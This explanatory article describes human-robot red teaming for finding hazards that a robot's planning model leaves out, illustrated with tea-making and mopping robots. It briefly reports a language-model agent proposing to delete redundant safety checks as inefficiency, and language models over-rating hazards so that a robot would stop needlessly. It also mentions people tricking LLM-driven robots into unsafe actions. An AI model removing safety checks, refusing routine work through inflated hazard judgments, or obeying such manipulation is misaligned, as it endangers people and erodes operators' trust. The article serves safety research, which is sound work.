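# Red teaming to find robot hazards: how people and robots challenge a robot's assumptions about its environment

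## What a robot assumes about its environment, and why people challenge it

Human-robot red teaming (HRRT) is a procedure for finding hazards that a robot's planning software does not account for. A robot that plans its own actions relies on a simplified description of its surroundings. In HRRT, people and software work together to challenge and revise that description, then pass the new version to the planner. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the procedure for robots that share a workplace with people, whether in a house or in a habitat on the Moon. The name comes from red teaming, an older practice in which a group is appointed to challenge a plan, a system or a line of reasoning.

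### How a robot's model works

Roboticists call the simplified description a model. In the notation of Sheetz and colleagues, a model is a pair,

*M* = (*S*, *A*),

where *S* is a set of states and *A* a set of actions. A state is a list of what holds at one moment, written in predicates: statements such as "door closed" that are either true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards according to the model.

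A tea-making household robot's model might contain the action *pour water into the mug*. The action's preconditions are that the robot is holding the kettle, the kettle has water in it and the spout is above the mug. Its effects are that the mug is full and the kettle no longer has water in it. Given a starting state (kettle on its base, mug on the counter) and a goal (mug full), the planner looks for a chain of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the robot performs it. Here, the chain is to grasp the kettle, move the spout above the mug and pour. Each step is a transition (*s*, *a*, *s′*), consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. To work out *s′*, a simple planner copies *s*, deletes the statements that the action makes false, adds the ones that it makes true and assumes that everything else stays the same.

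A more detailed model takes more computation. The pouring action uses four predicates, each true or false, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible states. Each additional predicate doubles that number, so thirty predicates give more than a billion states. Models in which actions have uncertain outcomes, or in which the robot cannot be sure which state it is in, take more computation still. HRRT does not depend on which kind of model the engineers chose, because it concerns what they left out.

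Suppose that someone reaches for the mug just as the robot tilts the kettle. Nothing in the model corresponds to a hand. All three preconditions are still true, the plan is still valid, and the robot pours boiling water over someone's fingers. In the model, the kitchen with the hand and the kitchen without it are one and the same state, and no planner can choose differently between two situations that its model does not tell apart. A better camera would not help by itself. Image software might label the hand correctly, but the plan has no precondition for that label to make false. (A separate emergency stop might prevent the burn, but somebody would have had to think of the hand in order to build one.)

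The failure here comes from the closed-world assumption, the practice of treating anything absent from the model as irrelevant to the task. Logicians use the term for a narrower rule, that any statement not listed as true counts as false. The difference matters for safety. If the model contains the predicate "hand above mug" and the sensors miss the hand, the planner works from a false statement, and engineers can trace the error and improve the sensing. Without that predicate, the model contains no false statement to trace, so checks against the model find no error and the hazard goes unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

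The effects a planner expects from an action also depend on assumptions. Expecting "mug full" after pouring assumes that the mug was upright, intact and empty to begin with. If it was already full, the water runs over the counter and onto the floor, where a person may slip on it, while the planner goes on to the next step.

### Hazard, consequence, risk

A hazard is a condition that may lead to harm, such as a kettle of boiling water, even if it never hurts anyone. The consequence is the harm that would follow if something went wrong, in this case a scald. Risk combines how likely the consequence is with how severe it would be. Lukewarm water is as easy to spill as boiling water but carries less risk because it does less damage. An empty kitchen also lowers the risk, because nobody is there to be scalded, even though the water is just as hot. Sheetz and colleagues draw these ideas from safety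 practice in government and industry, including NASA's requirements and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways a system can fail and what each failure would lead to.

Whether a robot's motion is safe depends on where the robot makes it. The same turn of the wrist can pour a hot drink into a mug or onto someone's hand, even if the joint angles, speed and spoken command are identical. A list of permitted motions therefore does little to ensure safety. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people can trick robots that run on large AI systems into unsafe actions, and that these robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account.

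A robot's context includes the building it works in. Sheetz and colleagues worked with two robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Valkyrie, a humanoid with legs, stood in for a household robot. The other belongs to iMETRO, a facility for testing what robots would need to do as assistants in a lunar habitat. Confined space, dangerous surroundings and the cost of travel all make work in a habitat riskier than work in a house. Houses have their own complications, such as the curious children and pets in one of the study's household settings. The two robots also differ in how they can reduce a risk they have detected, so a response that suits one may be unavailable to the other.

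### Why the model cannot include everything

The robot's model can include the hand, but it can't include everything else in the kitchen. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and a co-author of the HRRT paper, explained why three years earlier in *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022). He starts from the premise that the physical and social world is unboundedly complex, so no person or conceivable computer can reason with all of it. Anyone who wants to reach a conclusion has to pick out a few factors and treat the rest as negligible.

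Simplifying a model usually does no harm. An astronomer computing orbits treats the Sun, Earth and Moon as points that have mass but no size. To predict an eclipse, she then switches to a second model in which they have size and shape and cast shadows. Neither model can predict the eclipse alone, and a combination of the two would be too complex to use.

A model becomes dangerous when a factor it omits turns out to matter, and Kuipers describes two ways this can happen. First, the model's builder may leave something out without thinking about it. One insurance company used the cost of treatment to measure how ill patients were. Because minority patients had historically received less treatment for the same illness, the company's model rated their diseases as less severe on the same clinical evidence. Second, a sound model may be used where its simplifications no longer hold. Someone jumping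 off a garage roof can ignore air resistance, but a model that leaves it out cannot explain what a parachute does for someone jumping from an aeroplane. A household robot's model would have this second problem if it were used unchanged in a lunar habitat.

Kuipers worries most about models that are nearly always right, because users come to trust them and then rely on them in the rare case where they are badly wrong. For example, the tea-making robot might well pour a thousand cups before anyone reaches across.

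Such an omission is called an unknown unknown, meaning a factor that matters to safety but that nobody on the team has thought to model. Kuipers also uses the phrase more loosely, for everything outside a model, and adds in a footnote that a builder may knowingly omit something while the user, especially an artificial one, has no idea that it is missing. People can learn about deliberate omissions simply by asking the builder, but they have to search for factors that nobody considered.

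A robot's assumptions can leave out earlier moments as well as objects. In a well-known puzzle about self-driving cars, the car must either hit several pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill its passengers. Kuipers objects that the puzzle starts too late, because the car could have slowed down earlier, when the road narrowed and it was going too fast. He calls that place the "upstream decision point". He argues that the designers' responsibility lies with this earlier decision, not with programming a right answer for the rare case where the dilemma might still arise, because by then both options are bad. The tea-making robot's upstream decision point comes before it lifts the kettle, when it can still wait for the person to move away.

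Kuipers argues from examples and does not measure how often omitted factors cause harm. The closest he comes to a test is to say that a model is probably missing something when it leads to a choice that is obviously worse than an available alternative. This helps an analyst who can compare both outcomes on paper, but in a kitchen, people may not notice the problem until someone is burned. He observes that most people can detect and correct such failures, and that AI systems, as of 2022, seldom could. If he is right, people should be part of any search for what a model lacks, though he does not say how they should conduct one.

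### From war games to computational red teams

Red teaming is one way to challenge a robot's assumptions about its environment. Wheeler (2012), in *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, traces the term to American war games of the Cold War. The blue team represented the United States, and the red team played the Soviet Union and tried to work out what it might do. Prussian officers were already training with war games in the early 1800s. Computer-security specialists later adopted the red-team vocabulary. Their red teams try to break into an organisation's network, with its permission, and report how they got in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats the red teaming of AI systems as a specialised form of this security work.

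For robots, the most useful point in Wheeler's account is that red teaming doesn't need an enemy. Red may stand for a disease, arctic frost, radiation, a flood or a wildfire. In his view, red teaming means that an independent party challenges someone's reasoning to improve the decisions that come out of it. In this sense, a person reaching for a mug is a proper subject for a red team, even though they have no hostile intentions.

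Computational red teaming uses software to do some of the work. Wheeler credits the term to a 2006 paper by Yang and colleagues, which came out of a collaboration between his organisation and the University of New South Wales. A simulation can examine far more states than a person could in the same time, record all of them, and sometimes find combinations that nobody had predicted. Wheeler also describes a computer as entirely objective "within the scope of its original programming". That qualification is important here, because a program could check all sixteen states of the pouring example in an instant without considering a hand, since none of those states includes one.

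Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Red Teaming*, distinguished five levels on which such systems work. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, in this case a program. In the summary that Sheetz and colleagues give, the levels are:

- **CRT0:** an agent decides by a generic method and never changes.
- **CRT1:** each agent learns separately from its dealings with the environment and changes the way it decides.
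- **CRT2:** a team of agents learns together, against an opposing team whose strategy stays fixed.
- **CRT3:** teams of agents adapt while the environment changes around them.
- **CRT4:** agents and teams reflect on their own biases and unlearn them.

Sheetz and colleagues modeled HRRT on CRT2, CRT3 and CRT4, the only CRT levels that concern teams, so HRRT's levels start at 2. The team lists possibilities at level 2, challenges assumptions at level 3, and reflects on what is missing at level 4. The resemblance to CRT is loose, because the levels of Abbass and colleagues describe how far a system can adapt, whereas a human-robot team works through all three HRRT levels in order in every round.

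### The proposal of Sheetz and colleagues

Emily Sheetz developed HRRT as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, with Kuipers and seven colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Their paper appeared as a preprint in August 2025, with no journal or conference listed. Her dissertation, *Tool-Use Robot Manipulation Tasks for Cooperative and Explainable Operations in Safety-Critical Domains* (Sheetz, 2025), covers the method at greater length and includes transcripts of the sessions.

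They object that many existing robots carry out a command without considering how to do so safely, and leave that judgement to the human operator, who may not be making it. They want the robot to do part of this work, which they call safety-aware reasoning and divide into four components. The tea-making robot would need all of them. Hazard identification means noticing that a hand is close to the spout. Risk assessment means estimating how likely a scald is and how bad it would be. Risk mitigation means lowering the risk, for example by slowing down, stopping or asking for help. Safety reporting means telling the person what the robot found and why it stopped. Reporting is included to support trust, because people stop using a robot whose behaviour they cannot explain, and they come to harm when they rely on one beyond its real abilities.

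All four depend on the model. A robot cannot look for a hazard that its model cannot express, and it can hardly assess or report one. Sheetz and colleagues therefore describe the aim of HRRT as a search through all possible models of a setting for a model *M′* that contains more information about doing the task safely than the current model *M*. For the tea-making robot, *M′* might add the predicate "hands clear of the mug" as a fourth precondition of pouring, and an action that can make it true, such as asking the person to move.

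The red team challenges the model, and the blue team keeps it, answers the challenges and revises it. Each team combines people with computational agents. Sheetz and colleagues want people involved because they think software alone should not make ethical judgements on which someone's safety may depend. Both teams work on one shared model and neither plays an enemy, so a challenge that exposes a gap in the model is a success for both.

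Most people in AI now use "red teaming" to mean something different. Testers or automated tools write hostile prompts meant to get a language model (here, a trained network that produces text) to say something it should refuse to say, and developers can use the prompts that work to train the system to resist them. In the kitchen, "Make me some tea" is an innocent request, and a filter that examined only the words would rightly let it through. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual AI models and neglecting what arises when models, users and environments interact, and the scalded hand resulted from such an interaction.

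A robot that takes its orders through a language model can fail in both ways. Robey and colleagues worry that a person could trick such a robot into doing something unsafe. An HRRT session about kettles and mugs would not address that danger unless someone on the team raised it.

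## Preparing the session: the team, the scope and the starting model

A team's preparation partly determines whether anyone on it raises a danger. Before the first question, the team needs a description of the robot's task, a starting model for the red team to challenge, a place to keep facts that the robot should not use in planning, and people with the authority to change the model.

### The task and its limits

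A task description needs to cover where the robot works, who else may be there and what the robot may touch. "Make tea" is a poor description because it omits all of these. Sheetz and colleagues tried HRRT on eight settings, ranging from a lunar habitat to planning a trip abroad, and they summarise each in about a sentence. The wording matters even at that length. A team that has read about the children in the cleaning robot's house is more likely to ask what happens if one of them opens the cupboard where the bleach is. The description also has to define safety and harm for the setting. For the travel assistant, the worst outcome might be a traveller stranded without a passport, while in the habitat it might be the loss of breathable air.

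Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed red teaming of AI systems and found that the purpose of an exercise was often vague. Exercises also differed in what they tested, who took part and what anyone did with the findings. When the scope of a robot exercise is vague, a hazard can go untested. For example, a language model may pass spoken orders to the planner without anyone having decided whether the session covers it. The planner's engineers and the security staff may then each assume that the other group is handling commands meant to trick the model.

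The scope should therefore list what the session leaves out, so that the user can find out about the deliberate omissions Kuipers described, even after the builder has moved to another job.

### A small starting model

For each of the eight settings, Sheetz and colleagues began with a minimal model, which they call *M*⁰. A minimal model for the tea-making robot might have the four predicates of the pouring action and three actions: grasp the kettle, move the spout and pour.

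One reason to start small is to keep the list that the session produces short enough to read. At level 2, software goes through every state in the model and every action the robot can take in it. The pouring example's 16 states and these three actions give at most 16 × 3 = 48 combinations, which a person can read quickly. Ten more predicates would raise the maximum to 16,384 × 3 = 49,152, which is more than anyone will read.

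A minimal model also suits an experiment, because if *M*⁰ contains almost nothing, the researchers can credit nearly everything in the later versions to the session. But a team preparing a robot for a real kitchen would do better to start from the model that the robot already uses, including the hazards its engineers know about. Otherwise the team may spend its first hour rediscovering obvious hazards, such as hot kettles. It can keep the list of hazards manageable by taking one task at a time. It should also keep an untouched copy of the starting model so that it can tell afterwards what the session changed.

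### Facts that the robot should not plan with

Some of what the team knows does not belong in the model. Sheetz's dissertation gives the example of pounding down the door of an airlock, the chamber between a habitat's air and the vacuum outside. A strong robot may well be able to break through the door, and the people responsible for the robot should know that, but writing it into the model as an action would cause problems.

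Suppose the robot's goal is to get to the other side of a closed door. Doing this properly might take three actions (equalising the pressure, releasing the latch and pulling the door open), while pounding the door down takes one. A planner that favours short plans will select pounding unless the model also includes the effect of a broken door on the air supply. The planner is working correctly when it does this, because engineers list actions in a model so that the planner can use them.

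Alternatively, the team can put the fact in a knowledge base, a separate store that people can consult but the planner does not draw on for actions. The team may need the fact later, for instance when deciding how hard the robot may push on a door that sticks.

Storing a fact this way doesn't ensure that the robot acts safely. The robot might still damage the airlock with an ordinary "push door" action if nothing in the model limits the force. For each entry, someone has to check whether the model also needs a precondition that keeps the robot away from the danger.

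### Who takes part

HRRT has four roles, and in the study by Sheetz and colleagues software did most of the talking.

| Role | Job in the session | Who or what filled it in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Red human | Challenges the model and pursues weak answers | A person who contributed as little as possible |
| Red agent | Lists possibilities and assumptions, and asks questions | A chatbot with a branching script |
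| Blue human | Decides which changes go into the model | One of the researchers |
| Blue agent | Answers the questions and proposes new states and actions | ChatGPT |

The "robot" in these sessions was a chatbot with no camera or arm, and all its information about the habitat or the house came as text. The two physical robots, iMETRO and Valkyrie, took part only in separate trials. A robot standing in the kitchen might detect a wet floor or a cable across the doorway, but a chatbot can take account of these hazards only if somebody types them in. Someone on the team should therefore walk through the real room before the session and write down what is there.

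The red chatbot's script, or dialogue tree, determines which question can follow which answer. The chatbot asks about safety in general and about the particular setting, and it asks the awkward questions every time, even when the people are tired. It can't pursue an answer that the script's writer did not foresee, which is a good reason to have a person on the red team as well. Sheetz and colleagues kept that person's input to a minimum to avoid biasing the results in favour of the red team, so they tested a scripted questioner more than a red team of people and software working together.

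On the blue side, ChatGPT made many suggestions but often struggled to turn them into changes the team could make to the model. The blue human narrowed the suggestions to between two and five at each level. A round has three levels and most settings went through five rounds, so one person selected between 30 and 75 changes for most of the settings.

Every new state and action in those models came from ChatGPT. The researcher could only choose among its suggestions and steer it, so the models could not include a hazard that ChatGPT never suggested. Kuipers argues for including people because they can notice what a model lacks, but this arrangement made little use of that ability. The restriction is unnecessary outside an experiment, and anyone on the team should be able to propose a predicate.

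The blue human's authority matters as much as their judgement. If they can only recommend changes, the robot keeps using the old model until someone else acts. They need permission to change what the planner receives, even if the change slows the robot down. An earlier trial without people showed that they also need enough standing to refuse a bad suggestion and move on.

### What happened with software on both sides

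Sheetz's dissertation describes a trial in which software filled both the red and the blue role. It went wrong in three ways.

The participants kept returning to a depressurisation fault, a loss of air pressure in the habitat, without resolving it. Depressurisation deserves attention because it can kill everyone inside, but going over it repeatedly took time they could have spent discussing fire, or an astronaut's hand in the robot's gripper. A person with authority could have settled the matter, or recorded it as unresolved and moved on to the next hazard.

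The answers also came in inconsistent formats. People can usually cope with this because they understand that "shut the hatch" and "hatch_closed = true" concern the same thing. A program that updates a model from the answers can't be relied on to recognize this, and a planner needs exact names.

Lastly, the software treated useful redundancy as inefficiency. Engineers often include a second sensor or a repeated check so that one failure does not lead to an accident. When nothing fails, the duplicate contributes nothing, so a program looking for waste will flag it. Suppose the tea-making robot checks for hands before it lifts the kettle and again before it pours. Deleting the second check saves a moment but restores the original hazard, because someone may reach for the mug in between. This is the most worrying of the three failures because a proposal to remove a duplicate check looks like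 good engineering, while anyone reading a transcript would notice the other two, repetition and untidy answers.

Language models have improved a great deal since that trial, but work from 2026 suggests that two of the three problems remain.

### Do newer language models have the same problems?

The closest recent evidence on judging how much protection a situation needs comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had produced for real projects. All 3,000 cases in the collection involve a car producing drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic vary. Each model had to describe the hazard and identify who was at risk, then rate how often such a situation arises, how badly people could be hurt, and how well the driver or others could avoid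 the harm. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, uses these three ratings to determine a safety class, from no special safety requirement through A, B and C to D, the most demanding.

With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models named the people at risk almost perfectly. They did much worse at describing the chain of events in its particular setting, with a best score of 0.200 out of 1. For the safety class, the best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple set of fixed rules, one of which gives the top severity rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171, below the best model but above five of the eighteen combinations of model and prompt. They beat thirteen of the eighteen at rating whether people could avoid the harm.

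The models sometimes underestimated the safety requirement, which is relevant to the earlier trial. They put 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed in class A, B or C in the category with no special safety requirement. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, they did so in 41.0% of these cases. An HRRT team may therefore not get better judgement from its blue agent by asking it to explain itself.

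The models also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car was already slowing down from 40 kilometres an hour, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose class B because they judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision. The model treated the situation as almost uncontrollable and chose class D. A household robot that overestimated hazards in this way would keep stopping for people across the room, and its owner might soon switch off the safety function.

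These results show that a fluent account of a hazard is weak evidence that the software has judged the risk well, so the blue human should review the account and the risk judgment separately. The benchmark covers only cars and a single fault, so it doesn't show that the same models would delete a duplicate check in a lunar habitat.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical remedy for inconsistent answers. It presents a language-model tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that traces possible losses back to the control actions that could cause them. The paper describes familiar faults in such tools, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or writing a requirement too vague to test, like "the system should be safe". The new tool doesn't rely on the language model to remember every case. For each control action,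 ordinary program code creates four empty slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe under the method, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

The tea-making robot's three actions would produce twelve slots. Among those for pouring, the slot for pouring when it is dangerous would cover the hand, and the slot for pouring for too long would cover the wet floor. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording and missing links. While errors remain, it will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason, but the engineer can always read the faulty version to repair it.

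Inconsistent names also caused trouble when the tool compared the work of two language models. An early version reported total disagreement because the models had named the same components differently. The replacement compares the words in each item, and it still misses many paraphrases. A comparison based on meaning found between 43 and 61 percentage points more matches for most kinds of item. In an HRRT session, "hand near mug" and "person reaching for cup" could enter the model as two predicates, which would double the number of states without adding information. The team can avoid this by agreeing on a list of names beforehand and having one person approve additions.

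Specific written instructions also helped. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules for safety analysis, which raised the mean safety score on twenty hostile test prompts from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise the score. Tetteh and colleagues' tool also records which model and settings produced each result. Sheetz and colleagues cite ChatGPT by name and year but give no version, which makes their sessions harder to repeat now that the product has changed.

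Fixed slots might also stop a conversation from going in circles, because each slot comes up once, but this is a guess. Neither of the 2026 studies had two programs question each other at length, so it is unknown whether current models would still get stuck on the depressurisation fault.

### Choosing the people

Sheetz and colleagues leave recruiting independent experts to future work, which limits what their results can show. A team therefore has to choose its people largely by reasoning about what each person is likely to know.

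Domain experts know how the setting behaves. In a habitat, an astronaut or a life-support engineer can say which alarms leave an hour to respond and which leave a minute. Residents know what people really do there, including habits that no kettle manual will mention. For example, someone always reaches across the counter for the sugar while the tea is being made.

Safety engineers can turn a vague worry into a hazard with a stated consequence and a way to reduce the risk. A team may need more than one, because even trained engineers can disagree. In the collection that Wu and colleagues assembled, two engineers trained on shared definitions reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. A kitchen team without shared definitions would probably agree less often.

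People who have worked on a robot for two years no longer notice some of its assumptions. An outsider may question them, for example by asking why the mug is always in the same place. But a team made up entirely of outsiders would be slow, because many of their questions would have dull answers, and it would miss technical hazards.

The engineer who built the model belongs on the blue team, because the others need to know why it was built that way. Residents and outsiders are better placed on the red team, since Wheeler's account of red teaming calls for an independent challenge and they have no work to defend. Domain experts could join either team. If there is only one, the red team probably needs them more, because a scripted chatbot cannot detect a confident but wrong answer about air pressure.

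Research on structured dissent supports choosing people who already have doubts. Groups often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against them, whatever that person really thinks. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with having a member who really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions of devil's advocate tested. The groups in the study were not looking for robot hazards, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, a parent who doubts that the robot should handle boiling water near a toddler is likely to be a better red human than a colleague told to object. The scripted chatbot is furthest from a real dissenter, because it has no opinions.

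The premortem is a way to draw out doubts that people already have. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Team members imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down why. Because everyone has to criticize the plan, it is easier for people who would not normally contradict a manager to speak up. Klein cites earlier research for the claim that imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify its causes correctly by 30%.

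That research supports the claim less strongly than the figure suggests. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, found that placing an event in the past made little difference to how people explained it. Telling them that it was certain to happen had a strong effect, and they gave longer explanations with more concrete incidents. This is a reason for a red team to state the accident as a fact ("a visitor has been scalded") and ask how it happened. Longer explanations are not necessarily correct, so the blue team still has to check them.

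### Why the operator's trust is not enough

The person who will operate the robot should take part too, but the blue team shouldn't rely on them as the safeguard. The team could answer almost any challenge by saying that the operator will see the problem and step in. That answer assumes the operator will distrust the robot at the right moment, and a well-known experiment suggests that people may not.

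In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant follow a guide robot in an ordinary situation, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. Participants could follow the robot or leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot failed in other ways. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not go back to the door they knew.

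The researchers could persuade people not to follow the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some followed it even then, in some cases towards a room blocked by furniture. The researchers considered whether participants had sensed that the fire was not real, felt that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or simply been polite. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. A trained astronaut might well behave differently, so the result of 26 out of 26 is not a reliable forecast for a lunar habitat.

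These people kept relying on the robot even though half of them had direct evidence that it was unreliable and all of them had another way out. Someone whose tea-making robot has never spilled has even less reason to watch the spout. The blue team should therefore add "the operator will notice" to the list of assumptions for the red team to challenge, and the model should contain a precondition, such as "hands clear of the mug", that the robot always checks, even when someone is watching.

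## Running the session: possibilities, assumptions and missing factors

Sheetz and colleagues call each round of the three levels an iteration. The blue team can revise the model after every level, and the red team challenges the latest version in the next round. Software can produce the material for levels 2 and 3 directly from the model, but level 4 needs people because the team is looking for what the model leaves out.

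Sheetz and colleagues write each level as a function, a rule that turns an input into an output. In their formulas, ℳ stands for the set of all possible models.

### Level 2: listing the possibilities

The input to level 2 is the current model, and the output is a list of everything that can happen in it:

ℋ₂ : ℳ → *S* × *A* × *S*

ℋ₂ takes a model and returns the whole list of transitions. (The surrounding text makes this clear, although the formula, read strictly, describes a function that returns only one.) For each state, the software finds the actions whose preconditions hold, works out the next state each would lead to, and records the state, the action and the next state.

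The tea-making robot can pour only when it is holding the kettle, the kettle has water in it, and the kettle is above the mug. Two of the sixteen states meet these three preconditions. In one the mug still needs filling, and in the other it is already full, so pouring sends hot water over the counter. The list has a line for each, so a person reading it can spot the spill without having to imagine it first. The planner can't detect the spill, because both lines end in the same state, with a full mug and no water in the kettle.

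The blue team can respond to a line by reinforcing a valid possibility, preventing an invalid one, or working out what the robot should do if something unlikely happens. The team can prevent the spill by adding one precondition, "mug not full". The blue human decides which changes to accept, here and at the other two levels, and the result is a revised model, *M*₂′.

The list still has no line for a hand above the mug, because the model has no predicate for one.

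### Level 3: challenging the assumptions

At level 3, the software breaks the model's actions down into the assumptions behind them:

ℋ₃ : ℳ → Ω_pre × Ω_post

The input is again a model. The output is two sets of assumptions, one about preconditions and one about effects, which Sheetz and colleagues call post-conditions. An assumption about a precondition has the form ω_pre = ({*s*}, *a*), where {*s*} is a set of states that allow the action *a*. The team assumes that the robot can get into one of those states. An assumption about an effect has the form ω_post = (*a*, {*s*}), which means the team assumes that *a* brings about the states in {*s*}.

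A program can turn each assumption into a question by filling in a template. Pouring has three preconditions and two effects in the original model, so there are five questions. Can the robot always get hold of the kettle? Will there be water in it? Can the spout reach the mug? Does pouring always fill the mug, and does it always empty the kettle? This list stays much shorter than the one from level 2, because an extra precondition adds only one question.

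The blue team can respond by modifying the action, adding a validation action (one that checks whether something is true), or adding information the planner can use when a condition fails. For example, if pouring might not fill the mug, the robot could check the water level afterwards and ask for help if the mug is still half empty. These changes produce *M*₃′.

The software can only generate questions about conditions that someone has written down. "Hands clear of the mug" isn't yet a precondition of pouring, so the software won't generate a question about it. A person may still find the missing condition by asking why an effect would fail. The mug might end up half empty because it was cracked, someone moved it, or a hand was in the way. A team that answers "yes, pouring fills the mug" and goes on to the next question will miss the condition, so the red human should ask for at least one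 way each assumption could be false.

### Three revisions to "pick up sample"

The "pick up sample" action in Sheetz's dissertation shows how a model changes under this kind of questioning. The first revision added the type of sample. A later one required the robot to be available, and another required it not to be stuck.

The sample's type matters because a robot might have to handle a loose rock and a sealed tube differently. If the model doesn't distinguish between them, the planner can't choose a suitable grip or container. The robot's availability matters because a robot that is already carrying something or working on another job can't start a new job, even if the sample is in front of it.

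A robot can be available, with nothing else to do, and still be stuck. Questioning the same action again therefore exposed a condition that the earlier fix had left out. An engineer would probably have agreed with any of the three conditions if asked, but nobody had written them down because they were too obvious.

Each new precondition creates more work for the blue team. The robot needs a way to detect whether it is stuck, such as comparing how far it has moved with how far its wheels or legs should have carried it. The model also needs an action that can free the robot, or at least one that asks for help. Without such an action, a planner that starts with a stuck robot will report that no plan exists. This is better than producing a plan that can't work, but someone then has to notice the report and act on it.

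The revisions make the action more reliable, which is only part of making it safe. A robot that detects it is stuck can stop pulling before it damages something. But all three conditions concern only the robot and the sample, so they would not protect an astronaut whose glove is between them.

### Level 4: reflecting on what is missing

Level 4 takes everything the team has produced so far and adds a conversation:

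ℋ₄ : ℳ × ℋ₂(*M*) × ℋ₃(*M*) × Σ → ℳ

ℋ₄ takes the current model, the list of possibilities, the list of assumptions and the red chatbot's dialogue tree (Σ), and returns a new model, *M*₄′. The functions for levels 2 and 3 return lists that the blue team then uses to revise the model, whereas ℋ₄ includes the revising and the people who do it. Sheetz and colleagues hold that this level can't be fully automated because it involves ethical judgements. They also rely on people to decide which improvements come first.

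The formula uses the same *M* throughout, but the blue team may have changed the model twice by the time it reaches level 4. If the team has added a "mug not full" precondition, the old list of possibilities still contains the spill, and someone may waste time on a hazard the team has already dealt with. Running the software again before level 4 updates both lists.

The reflection questions in Sheetz's dissertation cover catastrophic failures, remote possibilities, trust in other agents and outside sources of failure cases.

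Asking about catastrophic failures lets the team work backwards from an accident. It can start with a badly scalded toddler, list the ways that could happen, and check whether the model has a predicate for each step. Levels 2 and 3 start from the model and work forwards to its consequences, so they never reach an accident that involves something the model leaves out.

When the blue human accepts only two to five changes at a level, they will usually choose a common possibility, such as a wet floor, over a remote one, such as a burst pipe. Someone should therefore ask separately how bad the rare event would be before dropping it.

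The question about trust covers people, other robots and anything else the robot depends on. A precondition such as "door closed" is also an assumption about people, because in practice the robot relies on someone to close the door. The evacuation experiment is a reason to ask the same question about an operator who is supposed to notice when the robot goes wrong.

The chatbot asked, "Are there external, independently verified resources for identifying failure cases in this domain?" Accident reports, product labels and maintenance records can describe hazards that team members have forgotten or never encountered. If a language model answers the question, someone has to read the sources it names.

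### A constructed example: mopping the kitchen

This constructed example does not come from the study. A robot mops the kitchen in a home with a small child and a dog. A parent closes the baby gate before the robot starts, and the robot opens the gate when it finishes.

The starting model, *M*⁰, has four predicates: "gate closed", "kitchen empty", "floor clean" and "floor dry". It has two actions.

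| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | Gate closed; kitchen empty | Floor clean; floor not dry |
| Open the gate | Gate closed; floor clean | Gate open |

The goal is a clean floor and an open gate, and the planner's solution is to mop the floor and then open the gate.

At level 2, the software goes through 16 states and 2 actions. Only eight of the 32 combinations are possible. Four of these involve mopping and end with a clean, wet floor behind a closed gate. In the other four, the robot opens the gate to a clean floor.

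| Kitchen empty? | Floor dry? | What happens | Blue team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The family can use the kitchen again | Keep this possibility |
| Yes | No | The child can run in and slip | Prevent it |
| No | Yes | Someone was already behind the closed gate | Find out how they got in |
| No | No | Someone was already on the wet floor | Find out how, and decide what the robot should do |

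The second row describes what happens under the robot's current plan. The model allows the gate to open as soon as the floor is clean, even though a freshly mopped floor is still wet. The blue team makes "floor dry" a precondition of opening the gate and adds a waiting action so the floor can dry. If the team added only the precondition, the planner could never plan to open the gate after mopping.

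As a side effect of the fix, the robot is no longer allowed to open the closed gate in the fourth row, where a child is behind it on the wet floor. Letting the child run out over the wet floor would hardly be better, so the robot needs another way to respond. The list doesn't show how the child got in, because no action in the model changes "kitchen empty".

The team takes that problem to level 3. The revised model's three actions have six preconditions and four effects in total, so the software produces ten questions. One concerns the assumption that the kitchen is empty when the robot mops. The planner treats mopping as a single step, even if it takes a quarter of an hour. The kitchen may well be empty at the start, but the child may climb over the gate halfway through.

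The blue team splits mopping into two actions, one for the far half of the floor and one for the half near the gate. It also adds actions for looking around and for calling an adult if someone has come in. A new predicate, "kitchen checked", becomes true when the robot looks around and false again when it mops, so the planner has to include a separate look before each half. The child could still come in between looks, so the robot also has to keep watching while it works.

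The team also questions how long the robot waits. The engineer who wrote the action had assumed that the floor would dry in twenty minutes, but it might take longer on a damp day. The team changes the action so that the robot waits until a moisture sensor gives a dry reading.

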